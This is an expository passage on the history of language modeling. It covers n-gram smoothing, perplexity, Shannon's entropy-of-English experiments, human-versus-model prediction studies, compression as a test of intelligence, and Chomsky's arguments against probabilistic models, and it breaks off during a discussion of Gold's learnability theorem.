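# Language modeling as a route to general AI, from n-gram models to GPT

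## What a language model does and how it is scored

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text, given the text so far. After the words "so long and thanks for", a good model of English gives "all" a high probability and "of" a very low one. Most current systems work with tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, but the arithmetic is the same and words are easier to follow. To produce text with a language model, a program draws the next word at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

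For decades, engineers used language models as parts of other systems. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (Goodman, 2001), a Microsoft Research technical report, lists their uses as speech recognition, optical character recognition, handwriting recognition, machine translation and spelling correction. It closes by warning graduate students, half as a joke and half as a complaint, that there was no hope of practical gains in speech recognition from better language models. By 2026, language models were central to artificial intelligence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 calls the AI company's most capable system a large language model and describes advances in coding, office work, mathematics and science.

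The training objective hardly changed between 2001 and 2026. In *A History of Large Language Models*, Gundersen sees no conceptual difference between a small neural network that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described in 2003 and today's strongest models, because researchers trained both to predict the next word. However, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe four stages of training, and next-word prediction on a huge body of general text (pretraining) is only the first. Developers then train the pretrained model on instructions paired with good responses, on human preferences between responses, and on problems with checkable answers. This leaves the question of how one objective could produce a component for speech recognizers in 2001 and the basis of the strongest AI systems by 2026.

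### From counts to probabilities

Next-word probabilities are enough to give the probability of a whole text. The link is the chain rule of probability, in which the upright bar means "given":

$$P(w_1 \dots w_n) = P(w_1)\times P(w_2\mid w_1)\times \cdots \times P(w_n\mid w_1 \dots w_{n-1})$$

The chain rule holds for any sequence and assumes nothing about language. The difficulty lies in estimating the factors on the right. The obvious method is to count. In *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) ask how likely "blue" is to follow "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". One could search a corpus (a collection of text) for every occurrence of this opening and count how often "blue" comes next. But people write new sentences all the time, and even the whole web is too small to give reliable counts for strings of that length.

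The classic remedy is to throw most of the context away. A trigram model assumes that the next word depends only on the two words before it, and estimates the probability of a word $z$ after the words $x$ and $y$ by counting in the training corpus:

$$P(z\mid x\,y) \approx \frac{\text{count}(x\,y\,z)}{\text{count}(x\,y)}$$

A bigram model uses one preceding word instead of two, and a unigram model uses none. All of these models are called n-gram models. Of all the probabilities an n-gram model could use, the ratios of counts make the training text most probable. Training a neural network for next-word prediction, as is still done in 2026, has the same goal, but it adjusts the network's internal numbers little by little to make the training text more probable.

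But counting quickly produces bad estimates. Goodman gives the example of "party on Tuesday". Suppose "party on" occurs 20 times in the training corpus and is never followed by "Tuesday". The model then gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0/20 after "party on", so an ordinary phrase is impossible under the model. By the chain rule, every text that contains the phrase also has probability zero, and a speech recognizer with this model could never output "Tuesday" there, however clearly the speaker pronounced it. Counting can also overestimate probabilities. If one of the 20 occurrences is "party on Stan Chen's birthday", the model gives "Stan" a probability of 1/20 after "party on", which is far too high.

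Most possible word sequences never appear in a given text. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, with a vocabulary of 29,066. That vocabulary allows about 844 million different word pairs and roughly 7 × 10¹⁷ four-word sequences, so nearly all of them have a count of zero, including many that are good English.

Smoothing is the general name for moving some probability from sequences that occurred in training to sequences that did not. One simple way mixes the trigram estimate with estimates from shorter contexts:

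$$\hat P(z\mid x\,y) = \lambda_3 P(z\mid x\,y) + \lambda_2 P(z\mid y) + \lambda_1 P(z)$$

The weights $\lambda$ add up to 1, and researchers choose them using text held out from the training corpus. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and "Tuesday" follows "on" once in a hundred times and makes up one word in 2,000 overall. The smoothed probability of "Tuesday" after "party on" is then 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.0005, or about 0.003. The probability of "Stan" drops from 0.05 to about 0.03.

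How much probability to move, and where to move it, matters a good deal. The crudest method adds one to every count. In Jurafsky and Martin's corpus of questions to a restaurant guide, this cuts the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26, because so much of the total goes to pairs that never occurred. The statistician I. J. Good provided a better rule, which reserves for unseen sequences a share of probability about equal to the number of sequences that occurred exactly once, divided by the size of the training set. Kneser-Ney smoothing, which did best in every condition Goodman tested, improves the choice of where the probability goes. "Francisco" is a fairly common word, but it almost always follows "San", so it is unlikely to follow "on". The method therefore gives more probability to words that have followed many different words, such as "Tuesday".

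No smoothing of this kind lets an n-gram model learn about Tuesday from "party on Monday", because the model treats the two weekdays as unrelated symbols.

### Cross-entropy and perplexity

To compare two language models, researchers run both on a test text that neither saw in training and ask which gives it the higher probability. The raw probability shrinks as the text gets longer, so they take logarithms and average over the $N$ words of the test. The result is the cross-entropy:

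$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 P(w_i\mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

$H$ is measured in bits. A word adds one bit to the total if the model gave it probability 1/2, two bits if 1/4, and ten bits if 1/1024. $H$ is thus the average number of bits per word that an ideal compression program would need to store the text using the model's probabilities. Developers of neural networks usually call the same quantity the loss and often compute it with natural logarithms, which gives a result in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

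Perplexity is the same score on another scale:

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{H}$$

A model that spreads its probability evenly over 100 words at every step has a perplexity of 100, so perplexity can be read loosely as the number of equally likely options for the next word. Lower is better on both scales.

The sentence "i want english food", from the restaurant questions, is short enough to work through by hand. The table uses Jurafsky and Martin's bigram probabilities for it. The end of the sentence counts as a fifth thing to predict, after the four words.

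| Word to predict | Word before it | Probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | (start of sentence) | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| want | i | 0.33 | 1.60 |
| english | want | 0.0011 | 9.83 |
| food | english | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| (end of sentence) | food | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The five probabilities multiply to 0.000031, and their negative base-2 logarithms add up to about 15 bits. That is an average of 3.0 bits per word over five predictions, or a perplexity of 8. Nearly two thirds of the total comes from the word "english". Replacing it with "chinese" lowers the average to about 2.5 bits per word and the perplexity to 5.6, although the grammar is identical. The difference reflects what people in Berkeley, California, wanted to eat. Even a table of word pairs therefore captures facts about the world when those facts affect which word comes next.

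Perplexity is much higher on ordinary prose. Jurafsky and Martin report results for n-gram models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. The unigram model had a perplexity of 962, the bigram model 170 and the trigram model 109, which correspond to 9.9, 7.4 and 6.8 bits per word. The trigram figure is well above the 8 for the restaurant question largely because newspaper text is harder to predict. Perplexities are comparable only when the test text and the vocabulary are the same.

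If the text came from a fixed random source, no model could score below the entropy of that source, which is the unpredictability that remains even when one knows the true probabilities. In 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, studied how much information English carries by having people guess hidden letters.

Progress looks larger in perplexity than in cross-entropy. When perplexity falls from 100 to 90, a 10% reduction, cross-entropy falls from 6.64 to 6.49 bits per word, or about 2%. Any 10% cut in perplexity saves the same 0.15 bits per word, whatever the starting value, and halving perplexity saves exactly one bit. Goodman suspected that researchers preferred perplexity because a 20% reduction sounds much better than 0.32 bits. Goodman's best combination of techniques cut perplexity by 41% against a standard trigram model, on a training corpus of 284 million words.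 This saved about three quarters of a bit per word and was perhaps the largest improvement then reported over a fair baseline on that much text.

The average alone doesn't show whether an improvement of 0.15 bits per word is large or small. Over a text of a thousand words, it adds up to about 150 bits, which means that the better model gives the whole text a probability about 2¹⁵⁰ times as high. The improvement may also be uneven. If all of it fell on one word in fifty, the probability of each of those words could have risen from about 1 in 200 to near certainty. They might be words like the last one in "The square root of 4 is 2", which takes some arithmetic to predict well, or the name of an author after the title of a book. A model could get much better at predicting these words while its perplexity changed by an amount that a speech engineer would consider negligible.

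### A component and a general system

A speech recognizer may have to decide whether someone said "I will be back soonish" or "I will be bassoon dish". The two sound nearly the same, so the recognizer combines a score for the sound with a language model's probability for the words. Since the language model's value here is what it adds to the recognizer, the direct way to compare two models is to run the recognizer with each and count the mistakes in the transcripts. Jurafsky and Martin call this extrinsic evaluation. Perplexity is an intrinsic measure, which needs no recognizer and takes much less computation. It usually correlates with results on the task, but this isn't guaranteed. In one of Goodman's comparisons, a 38% reduction in perplexity came with only 8.9% fewer word errors.

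A test like this measures only knowledge that changes the choice between candidate transcripts. If a language model had learned who wrote *The Origin of Species*, that knowledge would help a speech recognizer only on the rare occasion when a speaker mumbled the name Darwin.

General capability is one system's ability to do many different tasks, including tasks that nobody specifically trained it for. A language model can be such a system because many tasks can be written as text to continue. Given the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" and a cue that an answer comes next, a good model puts a high probability on "Charles", and then on "Darwin", because its training text contained many questions followed by answers. The same model can continue a request for a translation or the first lines of a program. Jurafsky and Martin recount that before this approach took hold, the usual practice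 was to collect labeled examples for each problem and train a separate classifier on them.

Developers now run one model on many tests and often report an average. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on an open model with 16 billion parameters, gives an average of 73.2 across benchmarks for following instructions, reasoning, mathematics, coding and chat. Such averages are good evidence that a model can do many kinds of tasks. They are weaker evidence about tasks outside its training, since developers deliberately train for mathematics and coding. They also do not isolate what next-word prediction contributed, because the model is tested after the later stages of training.

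Developers still use cross-entropy routinely. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continuing the pretraining of an existing language model on a large body of mostly computer code, during which the loss on the developers' own codebase fell steadily. To test whether a lower loss would help with later programming tasks, the developers tried three amounts of extra pretraining on a smaller model. They found that the extra pretraining led to better performance after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. The report still describes the connection between the two stages as an area of active research.

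Three quantities describe the size of a language model and its training. Parameters are the numbers set during training, such as the stored probabilities of an n-gram model or the weights of a neural network like the transformer, the design behind most large language models. Training data is the text the model learns from, usually measured in words or tokens. Compute is the total arithmetic used in training, which for a neural network grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text.

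Language models and their training corpora have become much larger since 2001, when Goodman's 284 million words were a large corpus. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens, roughly fifty thousand times as much text. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026).

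## Shannon's guessing game and the entropy of English as a yardstick, from 1951

If English has a definite entropy, no model of English can have a lower cross-entropy, and the gap between the two shows how much the model's predictions could still improve. Claude Shannon defined the entropy of a language in the 1948 paper "A Mathematical Theory of Communication" and estimated the entropy of English at roughly 2.3 bits per letter, based on patterns of up to eight letters. Shannon's 1951 paper "Prediction and Entropy of Printed English" lowered the estimate to about one bit per letter, using an experiment in which a person guessed the next letter of a book. Later researchers used the result as a benchmark of human performance for machines to match.

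### Entropy from letter counts

If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry log₂ 26, or 4.70 bits. English is more predictable than that. Shannon's N-gram entropy is the average uncertainty about a letter for someone who knows the N−1 letters before it and all the relevant frequencies:

$$F_N = -\sum_{b,\,j} p(b,j)\,\log_2 p(j\mid b)$$

Here $b$ runs over all blocks of N−1 letters and $j$ over the letters that can follow. The entropy of the language is the limit of $F_N$ as N goes to infinity.

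Shannon used published frequency tables to calculate an entropy of 4.14 bits per letter from single letters, 3.56 from pairs and 3.3 from triples. The last figure is the least reliable, partly because the table of triples left out those that straddle two words, such as the "wow" in "two words". There were no tables for longer blocks, and with 27 symbols (the letters and the space) there are over 14 million possible blocks of five. Shannon got a lower estimate from word frequencies by treating each word as independent of its neighbors. The nth most common English word has a probability of about 0.1/n, which gives 11.82 bits per word, or 2.62 bits per letter at an average of 4.5 letters per word.

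### The guessing game

Speakers of a language know a great deal about its statistics, even though they cannot write them down, and Shannon's experiment used this knowledge. In the simplest version, a reader guesses the next character of an unfamiliar passage, learns the right answer and moves on to the next. On one passage, the reader guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly. Most of the mistakes were at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the sentence could continue in several ways.

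Shannon then rewrote the passage with a dash for every correct guess and the actual letter for every wrong one. This reduced text contains all the information in the original. To show this, Shannon imagined that the reader has a mathematically identical twin, who always makes the same guess in the same situation. Given only the reduced text, the twin could recover the whole passage by replacing each dash with their own guess. A good guesser leaves mostly dashes, and a string of mostly dashes takes few bits to store, so predicting a text well and compressing it well are the same problem. The twin is hypothetical for a human reader, but a computer program can be copied exactly, so one copy can compress a text and another can recover it.

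In the full experiment, the reader guessed each letter until they got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. He used 100 fifteen-letter samples from Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian*, and ran a similar test with 100 letters of context. The reader could consult a dictionary and tables of common letters, letter combinations and words. The first guess was right 36 times out of 100 when the reader knew two letters, and 80 times when they knew 100 letters. Guessing backwards, from the end of a passage towards its start, felt much harder but was almost as accurate, with 66 of 101 first guesses right compared with 70 forwards.

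### From guesses to bits

Let $q_i$ be the share of letters that the reader finds on guess number $i$. Shannon proved that for an ideal guesser, who always tries the letters in order of probability, the entropy lies between two sums:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{27} i\,(q_i-q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; F_N \;\le\; -\sum_{i=1}^{27} q_i\log_2 q_i$$

Mahoney's *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* lists the counts for the test with 100 letters of context. The reader needed one guess for 80 letters, two for 7, four for 3, five for 4 and six for 2. The other four letters took 7, 9, 12 and 14 guesses. An ideal guesser would never succeed more often on a later guess than on an earlier one, so the shares must be sorted in descending order: 0.80, 0.07, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and four of 0.01.

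The upper bound is the cost of storing the guess numbers one at a time, with short codes for the common ones:

$$0.80(0.32)+0.07(3.84)+0.04(4.64)+0.03(5.06)+0.02(5.64)+4\times0.01(6.64)\approx1.24$$

The sum is only an upper bound because high guess numbers cluster at the beginnings of words, and a code that exploited this pattern could use fewer bits.

The lower bound comes from the most favorable situation that could have produced the same shares, in which the next letter is always one of some number of equally likely candidates. If there are two candidates, the reader succeeds equally often on the first and second guess. It follows from the shares that $i(q_i-q_{i+1})$ is the fraction of letters with exactly $i$ candidates.

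| Equally likely candidates | Share of letters | Bits for each | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1.58 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 2.00 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 2.32 | 0.116 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 3.17 | 0.285 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.59 |

Shannon smoothed the counts a little before calculating and published 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

These numbers are fragile because nearly half of the lower bound depends on the four hardest letters out of a hundred. The proof of the lower bound also assumes ideal guessing, which no person manages, although Shannon's rough calculations suggested that other slack in the bound more than made up for this. Mahoney, a computer scientist at the Florida Institute of Technology, tried to narrow the range by having a compression program play the game. Since the program's probabilities are known, he could calculate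 its actual cross-entropy and compare it with the two bounds. It fell 91% of the way from the lower bound to the upper after 10,000 characters of a Thomas Hardy novel, and 62% of the way after the whole book. Mahoney assumed that a better predictor would land lower and concluded that English has at most 1.1 bits per character. This is a long extrapolation from a program that used only five characters of context.

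### Bettors, trigrams and crowds

A correct guess shows which letter the reader thought likeliest, but not by how much. In 1978 Tom Cover and R. C. King therefore asked people to bet. In this version, a player divides a sum of money among the 27 symbols, and the stake on the right one pays 27 to 1. If the player starts with one dollar and has $S_n$ dollars after $n$ letters, the entropy estimate, as Tune (2013) gives it in the lecture slides *Information Theory*, is

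$$\hat H = \log_2 27 - \frac{1}{n}\log_2 S_n$$

A player who always spreads the money evenly breaks even and scores about 4.75 bits per letter. A player who scores 1.25 bits multiplies the money about elevenfold with every letter. The stakes are probabilities, so the score is the player's cross-entropy. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) reports that individual players scored between 1.29 and 1.90 bits on the book Shannon used, and that a weighted average of their bets scored 1.25.

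That test covered only 75 letters. Kontoyiannis (1996), in *The Complexity and Entropy of Literary Styles*, applied one computer method to five 75-letter passages of Jane Austen and got estimates from 1.25 to 1.84 bits. The choice of sentence alone could therefore have changed the human score by half a bit.

Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, used a model's cross-entropy instead of human guesses to set the upper bound. The IBM researchers trained a trigram model on 583 million words of news, office mail, court depositions and parliamentary debates. They tested it on the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American prose from 1961, and reached 1.75 bits per character. A standard Unix compression program used 4.43 bits. Their figure covers 95 characters, including capitals, digits and punctuation, so it isn't directly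 comparable with Shannon's. They called the trigram idea "almost moronic" from a linguistic point of view and thought people would probably predict better than their model.

Teahan and Cleary made the comparison fairer by scanning all six volumes of Malone's life of Jefferson, reducing the text to 27 symbols and training a compression program on everything but the last chapter of the first volume. The program scored 1.49 bits on that chapter, and 1.46 after they added Jefferson's own writings to the training text. But it scored 1.73 on the 75 letters that Cover and King's players had bet on, against the players' combined 1.25, so people were still well ahead in 1996, at least on that passage. Teahan and Cleary saw no reason in principle why machines couldn't overtake people, but they doubted that models of letters alone would improve dramatically, because people could also use the meaning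 of the text.

Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment Using Mechanical Turk*, repeated the guessing game with 683 people recruited online. Shannon's only subject, they report, was his wife. The new experiment collected 172,954 predictions on sentences from *The Wall Street Journal*, finally enough for statistical analysis. With 100 characters of context, nearly 80% of first guesses were right, much as in 1951. But estimates from random sets of 100 sessions mostly ranged from 1.12 to 1.47 bits and tended to be too low. A stable estimate required about 1,000 sessions, so Shannon's figure of 1.3 bits could easily have been off by a tenth of a bit or more.

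"Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment Using Mechanical Turk" (2019), which repeated Shannon's game with online players, estimated about 1.41 bits per character from all the players and 1.22 from the best thousand sessions. The researchers preferred the lower figure because entropy depends on the best possible prediction, but choosing the sessions with the fewest guesses also favors easy sentences and lucky players. By then a neural network called Transformer-XL had scored 1.08 on Wikipedia text reduced to the same 27 symbols, the letters and the space. The network was tested on different text and used several hundred characters of context, so its lower score only suggests that it predicted English better than the players did.

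### People against models on the same text

As late as 2020, a talk about OpenAI's GPT-3 listed people as much better than the model at predicting text, with a perplexity of 12 against 20.5. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced the human figure to a study in which people had only rated how natural sentences looked. That study's researchers had estimated the "human" perplexity by fitting a curve to the ratings of some small models and extrapolating far beyond them.

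Shlegeris and colleagues compared people directly with language models. Sixty people read random web pages and made 18,530 guesses at the next token. They were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same collection of pages. Even GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with 125 million parameters, did better than every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which takes about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%. The human scores are much lower than the 80% in Shannon's game because most letters fall inside words that the reader has already recognized, while a token is often a whole word.

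Part of the gap came from the game itself. Players weren't used to text cut into tokens, and the gap shrank considerably when the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words. A second experiment estimated human perplexity by asking 54 people how much likelier one candidate token was than another. They did worse than the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. That result rests on only 120 test tokens and on people's stated probabilities, which are poorly calibrated. But GPT-3 was nearly twice as accurate as the human players, so better conditions seem unlikely to put people ahead of the larger models.

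### One entropy or many

Machines had therefore passed the human score, but the entropy of English was no easier to determine, partly because it depends on the text. Kontoyiannis estimated 0.92 bits per character for the King James Bible, 1.78 for Jane Austen and 2.12 for James Joyce, using half a million characters of each. Cover and King had already said that English has many sources, each with its own entropy.

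The floor also depends on how much of the text the predictor has seen. Shannon's bounds seemed to level off at around 100 letters, although Shannon added that paragraphs and chapters might make English still more predictable. In 1990 W. Hilberg argued that Shannon's data fitted a curve on which the entropy per letter keeps falling toward zero, in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of letters of context. Each page of a long text would then still add information, but less than the page before. The experiment by Ren and colleagues couldn't decide between the two views, because its results with 70 letters of context fit either one.

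Large language models can use far more context than anyone could test on people. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) measured how many bits per character four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters needed as the context grew. At 100 characters, the results lay within Shannon's bounds. On ordinary web text, the number of bits per character kept falling up to about 10,000 characters, the longest context tested, with no sign of a plateau, though much more slowly than Hilberg's curve predicts. Part of the decline occurred because the models could predict a growing fraction of tokens almost with certainty as they saw more of the document.

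Poetry was harder to predict and did seem to reach a plateau. Scheibner and colleagues caution that such differences may come more from the models' training data than from the texts themselves. Their measurements show that text from before the last sentence or two helps predict the next letter, but they are upper bounds, so they can't show that the entropy of web text is zero.

A figure such as 1.3 bits therefore depends on the book, the length of context and, in Shannon's case, the reader. Cross-entropy is still a sound way to compare two predictors on the same text, but it can't measure how far either is from perfect prediction unless the lowest achievable cross-entropy is known.

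### Compression as a test of intelligence

Some researchers thought the yardstick could be used to test for understanding, as well as to improve speech recognizers. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), Mahoney pointed out that completing "Roses are ___" seems to take the same knowledge of the world as answering "What are roses?". Cover made the stronger claim that once a computer compresses text as well as the best human, we should say that it understands the text.

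Burfoot (2011), in *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science*, gives the example of a story in which John goes to the liquor store and buys a bottle of something. A program predicting the word for what he buys can use a dictionary to rule out strings of letters that aren't words, and some grammar to restrict the choice to nouns. Knowing that bottles contain liquids narrows it further, as does knowing what liquor stores sell. If the story has mentioned that John's wife is cooking from a recipe that calls for vodka, a program that connects the two facts saves more bits. Grammar, general knowledge and inference all save bits, so a single score can reflect progress in any of them.

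Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* gives a formal argument that a program able to compress text perfectly could also pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's written answers from a person's. A perfect compressor needs the true probability of every possible conversation. A program that had them could calculate the probability of any reply to a question by dividing the probability of the question and reply together by the probability of the question alone. If it drew its replies at random in proportion to these probabilities, they would follow the same distribution as people's, and the judge could only guess.

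The Hutter Prize, which the AI researcher Marcus Hutter funds, turned this idea into a contest in 2006. Entrants first had to compress 100 megabytes of Wikipedia and now have to compress a gigabyte. The contest's official page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, describes compression as a path to general AI and gives the record as about 110 megabytes. The contest has paid out 29,945 of the 500,000 euros on offer. Its *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* page explains that the score includes the size of the decompression program, so entrants cannot hide the text inside it. This rule also penalizes large networks, because at one byte per parameter, the stored weights of even the smallest GPT-2 would take up more than the record. The contest thus discouraged training large models on far more than a gigabyte of text, the approach that later produced the best text predictors.

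The results from 2022 cast doubt on the claim, which Mahoney also made explicitly, that human-level prediction amounts to human-level intelligence. Even the smallest version of GPT-2 predicted tokens better than people did. Yet Shlegeris and colleagues note that people write more coherently than GPT-2, and they describe the models of the time as still below human level at answering questions and writing code.

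They give two main reasons for the mismatch. A writer needs only one good continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including details that don't affect whether a text is coherent. Predicting web pages also rewards an enormous memory for names, facts and stock phrases, which can make up for weak reasoning in the average score. If a model beats a person by half a bit on each of 900 ordinary tokens but loses by five bits on each of 20 tokens that depend on following an argument, it is still 350 bits ahead overall, though those 20 tokens may be the ones that matter for the task.

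Mahoney's argument about ideal compression still holds, since a perfect predictor would have to get the 20 tokens right too. The human-level claim could also be defended, because people may well know far more about English than they can express as guesses and bets. In that case, no experiment has measured their real score, and nobody can tell when a machine has reached it.

Burfoot made a prediction that doesn't depend on the human score. A small community on the margins of linguistics would devote itself to compressing English, and its best model would be dramatically better than existing methods at translation, parsing and other standard tasks. Burfoot wrote that the idea should be abandoned if the model proved useless for anything but compression. Language models did become useful well beyond prediction, but Burfoot had expected researchers to refine an explicit theory of English with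 fewer parameters than an n-gram model, and had criticized Mahoney and Hutter for believing in a single general-purpose compressor. The models that succeeded were general-purpose networks with up to billions of parameters and no hand-written rules of English.

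## Chomsky's case against probabilistic models of language, from 1957

Shannon's description of English as a probabilistic source lost most of its influence on American linguists after Noam Chomsky published *Syntactic Structures* in 1957. The book helped found generative linguistics, which describes a language as a system of rules that generate all its grammatical sentences and no others. Chomsky argued in the book that grammaticality is different from probability, and that a model which predicts each word from a fixed number of earlier words cannot represent English. He later argued that children hear too little language to learn its grammar from data alone, and that a close statistical imitation of language explains nothing about it. These arguments rest on different premises, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

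### Grammatical and probable sentences

Chomsky's most famous example is the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". It is nonsense, and so is its reversal, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", but English speakers accept only the original as grammatical. Chomsky assumed that neither sentence, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English, and that a statistical model must treat all word sequences absent from its data alike. Such a model would reject both sentences on the same grounds, so he concluded that speakers must use something other than probability to tell the sentences apart. In 1969 he called the probability of a sentence an entirely useless notion.

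The second assumption is true only of raw counts. Smoothing gives unseen sequences some probability, and Good had published his method four years before Chomsky's book. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, took up the challenge with a bigram model that works through hidden classes of words:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{c} P(y\mid c)\,P(c\mid x)$$

Given the word $x$, the model assigns a probability to each of 16 classes $c$, and each class assigns a probability to every possible next word $y$. Training finds the classes without labels. It starts from a guess, estimates which class best accounts for each word pair in the training text, recomputes the probabilities and repeats. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the model needs about 320,000 probabilities, compared with 100 million for a table of all word pairs. It therefore has to group words that behave alike, so what it learns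 from "party on Monday" can carry over to "party on Tuesday". After training on newspaper text, Pereira's model made Chomsky's grammatical sentence about 200,000 times as probable as its reversal.

Newspapers might have quoted the famous sentence, so Norvig, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, repeated the test with books published between 1800 and 1954. His model was cruder and had no word classes, but it still made the grammatical sentence about 10,000 times as probable as the ungrammatical one.

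Chomsky was thus wrong about what statistical models can do, but right that grammaticality and probability differ. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) give an example from GPT-2 in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. The model assigns "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common. Even when the words are the same, the difference can be small. GPT-2 makes "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily" only about eight times as probable as its reversal (Futrell, 2026, slides). A sentence's probability alone therefore can't establish whether it is grammatical, whatever the size of the model. Researchers instead compare the probabilities of sentences that differ in grammar and as little else as possible.

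### Dependencies across many words

Chomsky's argument against models that use only a fixed number of previous words is a proof, and it still holds. Norvig illustrates it with the sentence "I never, ever, ever fiddle around in any way with electrical equipment". If the subject is "she", the verb must be "fiddles", and a speaker can put any number of "ever"s in between. With enough "ever"s, the subject is too far back for an n-gram model to use, so the model gives "fiddles" the same probability whether the subject is "I" or "she".

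A machine could handle this case by storing one fact about the subject, but nested dependencies need more memory. In "The dog that the cats chase barks", the plural "cats" goes with "chase" and the singular "dog" with "barks", so the verbs come in the reverse order of their subjects. With $d$ nested subjects, there are $2^d$ patterns of singular and plural, each of which requires a different series of verbs. A machine with fewer than $2^d$ internal states must treat two of these patterns the same. If grammar sets no limit on $d$, no machine with a fixed number of states can generate exactly the grammatical sentences of English.

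People lose track of such sentences after a few levels of nesting, but Chomsky's premise is about what the rules allow, not what speakers can manage. Even if the premise is correct, the proof isn't an argument against probabilistic models in general. A probabilistic context-free grammar can nest phrases inside phrases because it has rules such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase", each with a probability attached. Norvig adds that every non-probabilistic grammar is a special case of a probabilistic one, with all probabilities set to 0 or 1. Probabilistic models as a class can therefore describe any language that ordinary grammars can.

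Some linguists nevertheless expected neural networks to share the limits of n-grams. Futrell and Mahowald recall that Robert Berwick and colleagues doubted in 2011 that recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the earlier text forward, could be much more powerful than bigram models. In 2015 Martin Everaert and colleagues thought that statistical methods in general couldn't distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" without built-in formal structures. The neural models of the time gave them little reason to think otherwise. For example, one of the best networks of 2011 produced the nonsensical phrase "consistent street forests".

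Later experiments tested directly whether a model's probabilities can reflect grammar separately from plausibility. A researcher gives the model the opening "The keys to the cabinet" and compares its probabilities for "are" and "is". Both verbs follow the same opening, so its plausibility cannot favor either one. The nearest noun, "cabinet", matches the wrong verb, and an n-gram model would need sequences of at least five words to connect "keys" with "are". Futrell and Mahowald report that, on sentences of this kind, GPT-2 assigned the correct verb the higher probability in all cases after plural subjects and in 79% of cases after singular subjects. People choose the right form about 85% of the time. Because "is" and "are" also differ in overall frequency, a further comparison measured the probability of the same verb after different subjects. "Is" was more probable after the subject that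 made it correct in all cases, and "are" in 95% of cases.

GPT-2 might still have relied on similar strings in its training text. In 2025, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues addressed this possibility by training networks on English-like text in which the verb was always right next to its subject. This text fit both a rule that the verb agrees with its subject and a rule that it agrees with the nearest noun before it. On sentences such as "The key to the cabinets is on the table", where the rules conflict, the networks made the verb agree with the subject. This is good evidence that a network trained only to predict text can learn a rule that depends on sentence structure.

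The evidence on questions like Everaert's is less settled. Futrell and Mahowald cite several studies in which neural models correctly linked a question phrase such as "how many cars" to the distant verb it belongs to. Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir found in 2024 that models still differed from people on syntactic islands, phrases that a question word cannot be moved out of.

### Learning a grammar from examples

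Children hear a limited sample of their language, and adults seldom tell them which sentences are ungrammatical. Many grammars fit any such sample, yet children who grow up with the same language arrive at much the same grammar. Chomsky concluded that people are born with a faculty specific to language, Universal Grammar, which rules out most of the other grammars. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

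A theorem that E. M. Gold published in 1967 seemed to give the argument a mathematical basis. Gold's learner hears grammatical sentences one at a time and after each one guesses which language they belong to. Every sentence of the true language turns up eventually, and the learner succeeds if it eventually guesses that language and never changes its guess. Suppose the candidate languages differ only in how often a speaker may say "very" before "good". One allows it once, the next up to twice, and so on, and another sets no limit. A learner that always assumes the maximum is the longest run of "very" it has heard will never settle if there is no limit. But if the learner decides at some point that there is no limit, and the true maximum is five, no sentence it hears will reveal the mistake.

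No strategy can succeed for every language in this set. Context-free grammars can describe all of these languages, so no strategy can succeed for every context-free language either.

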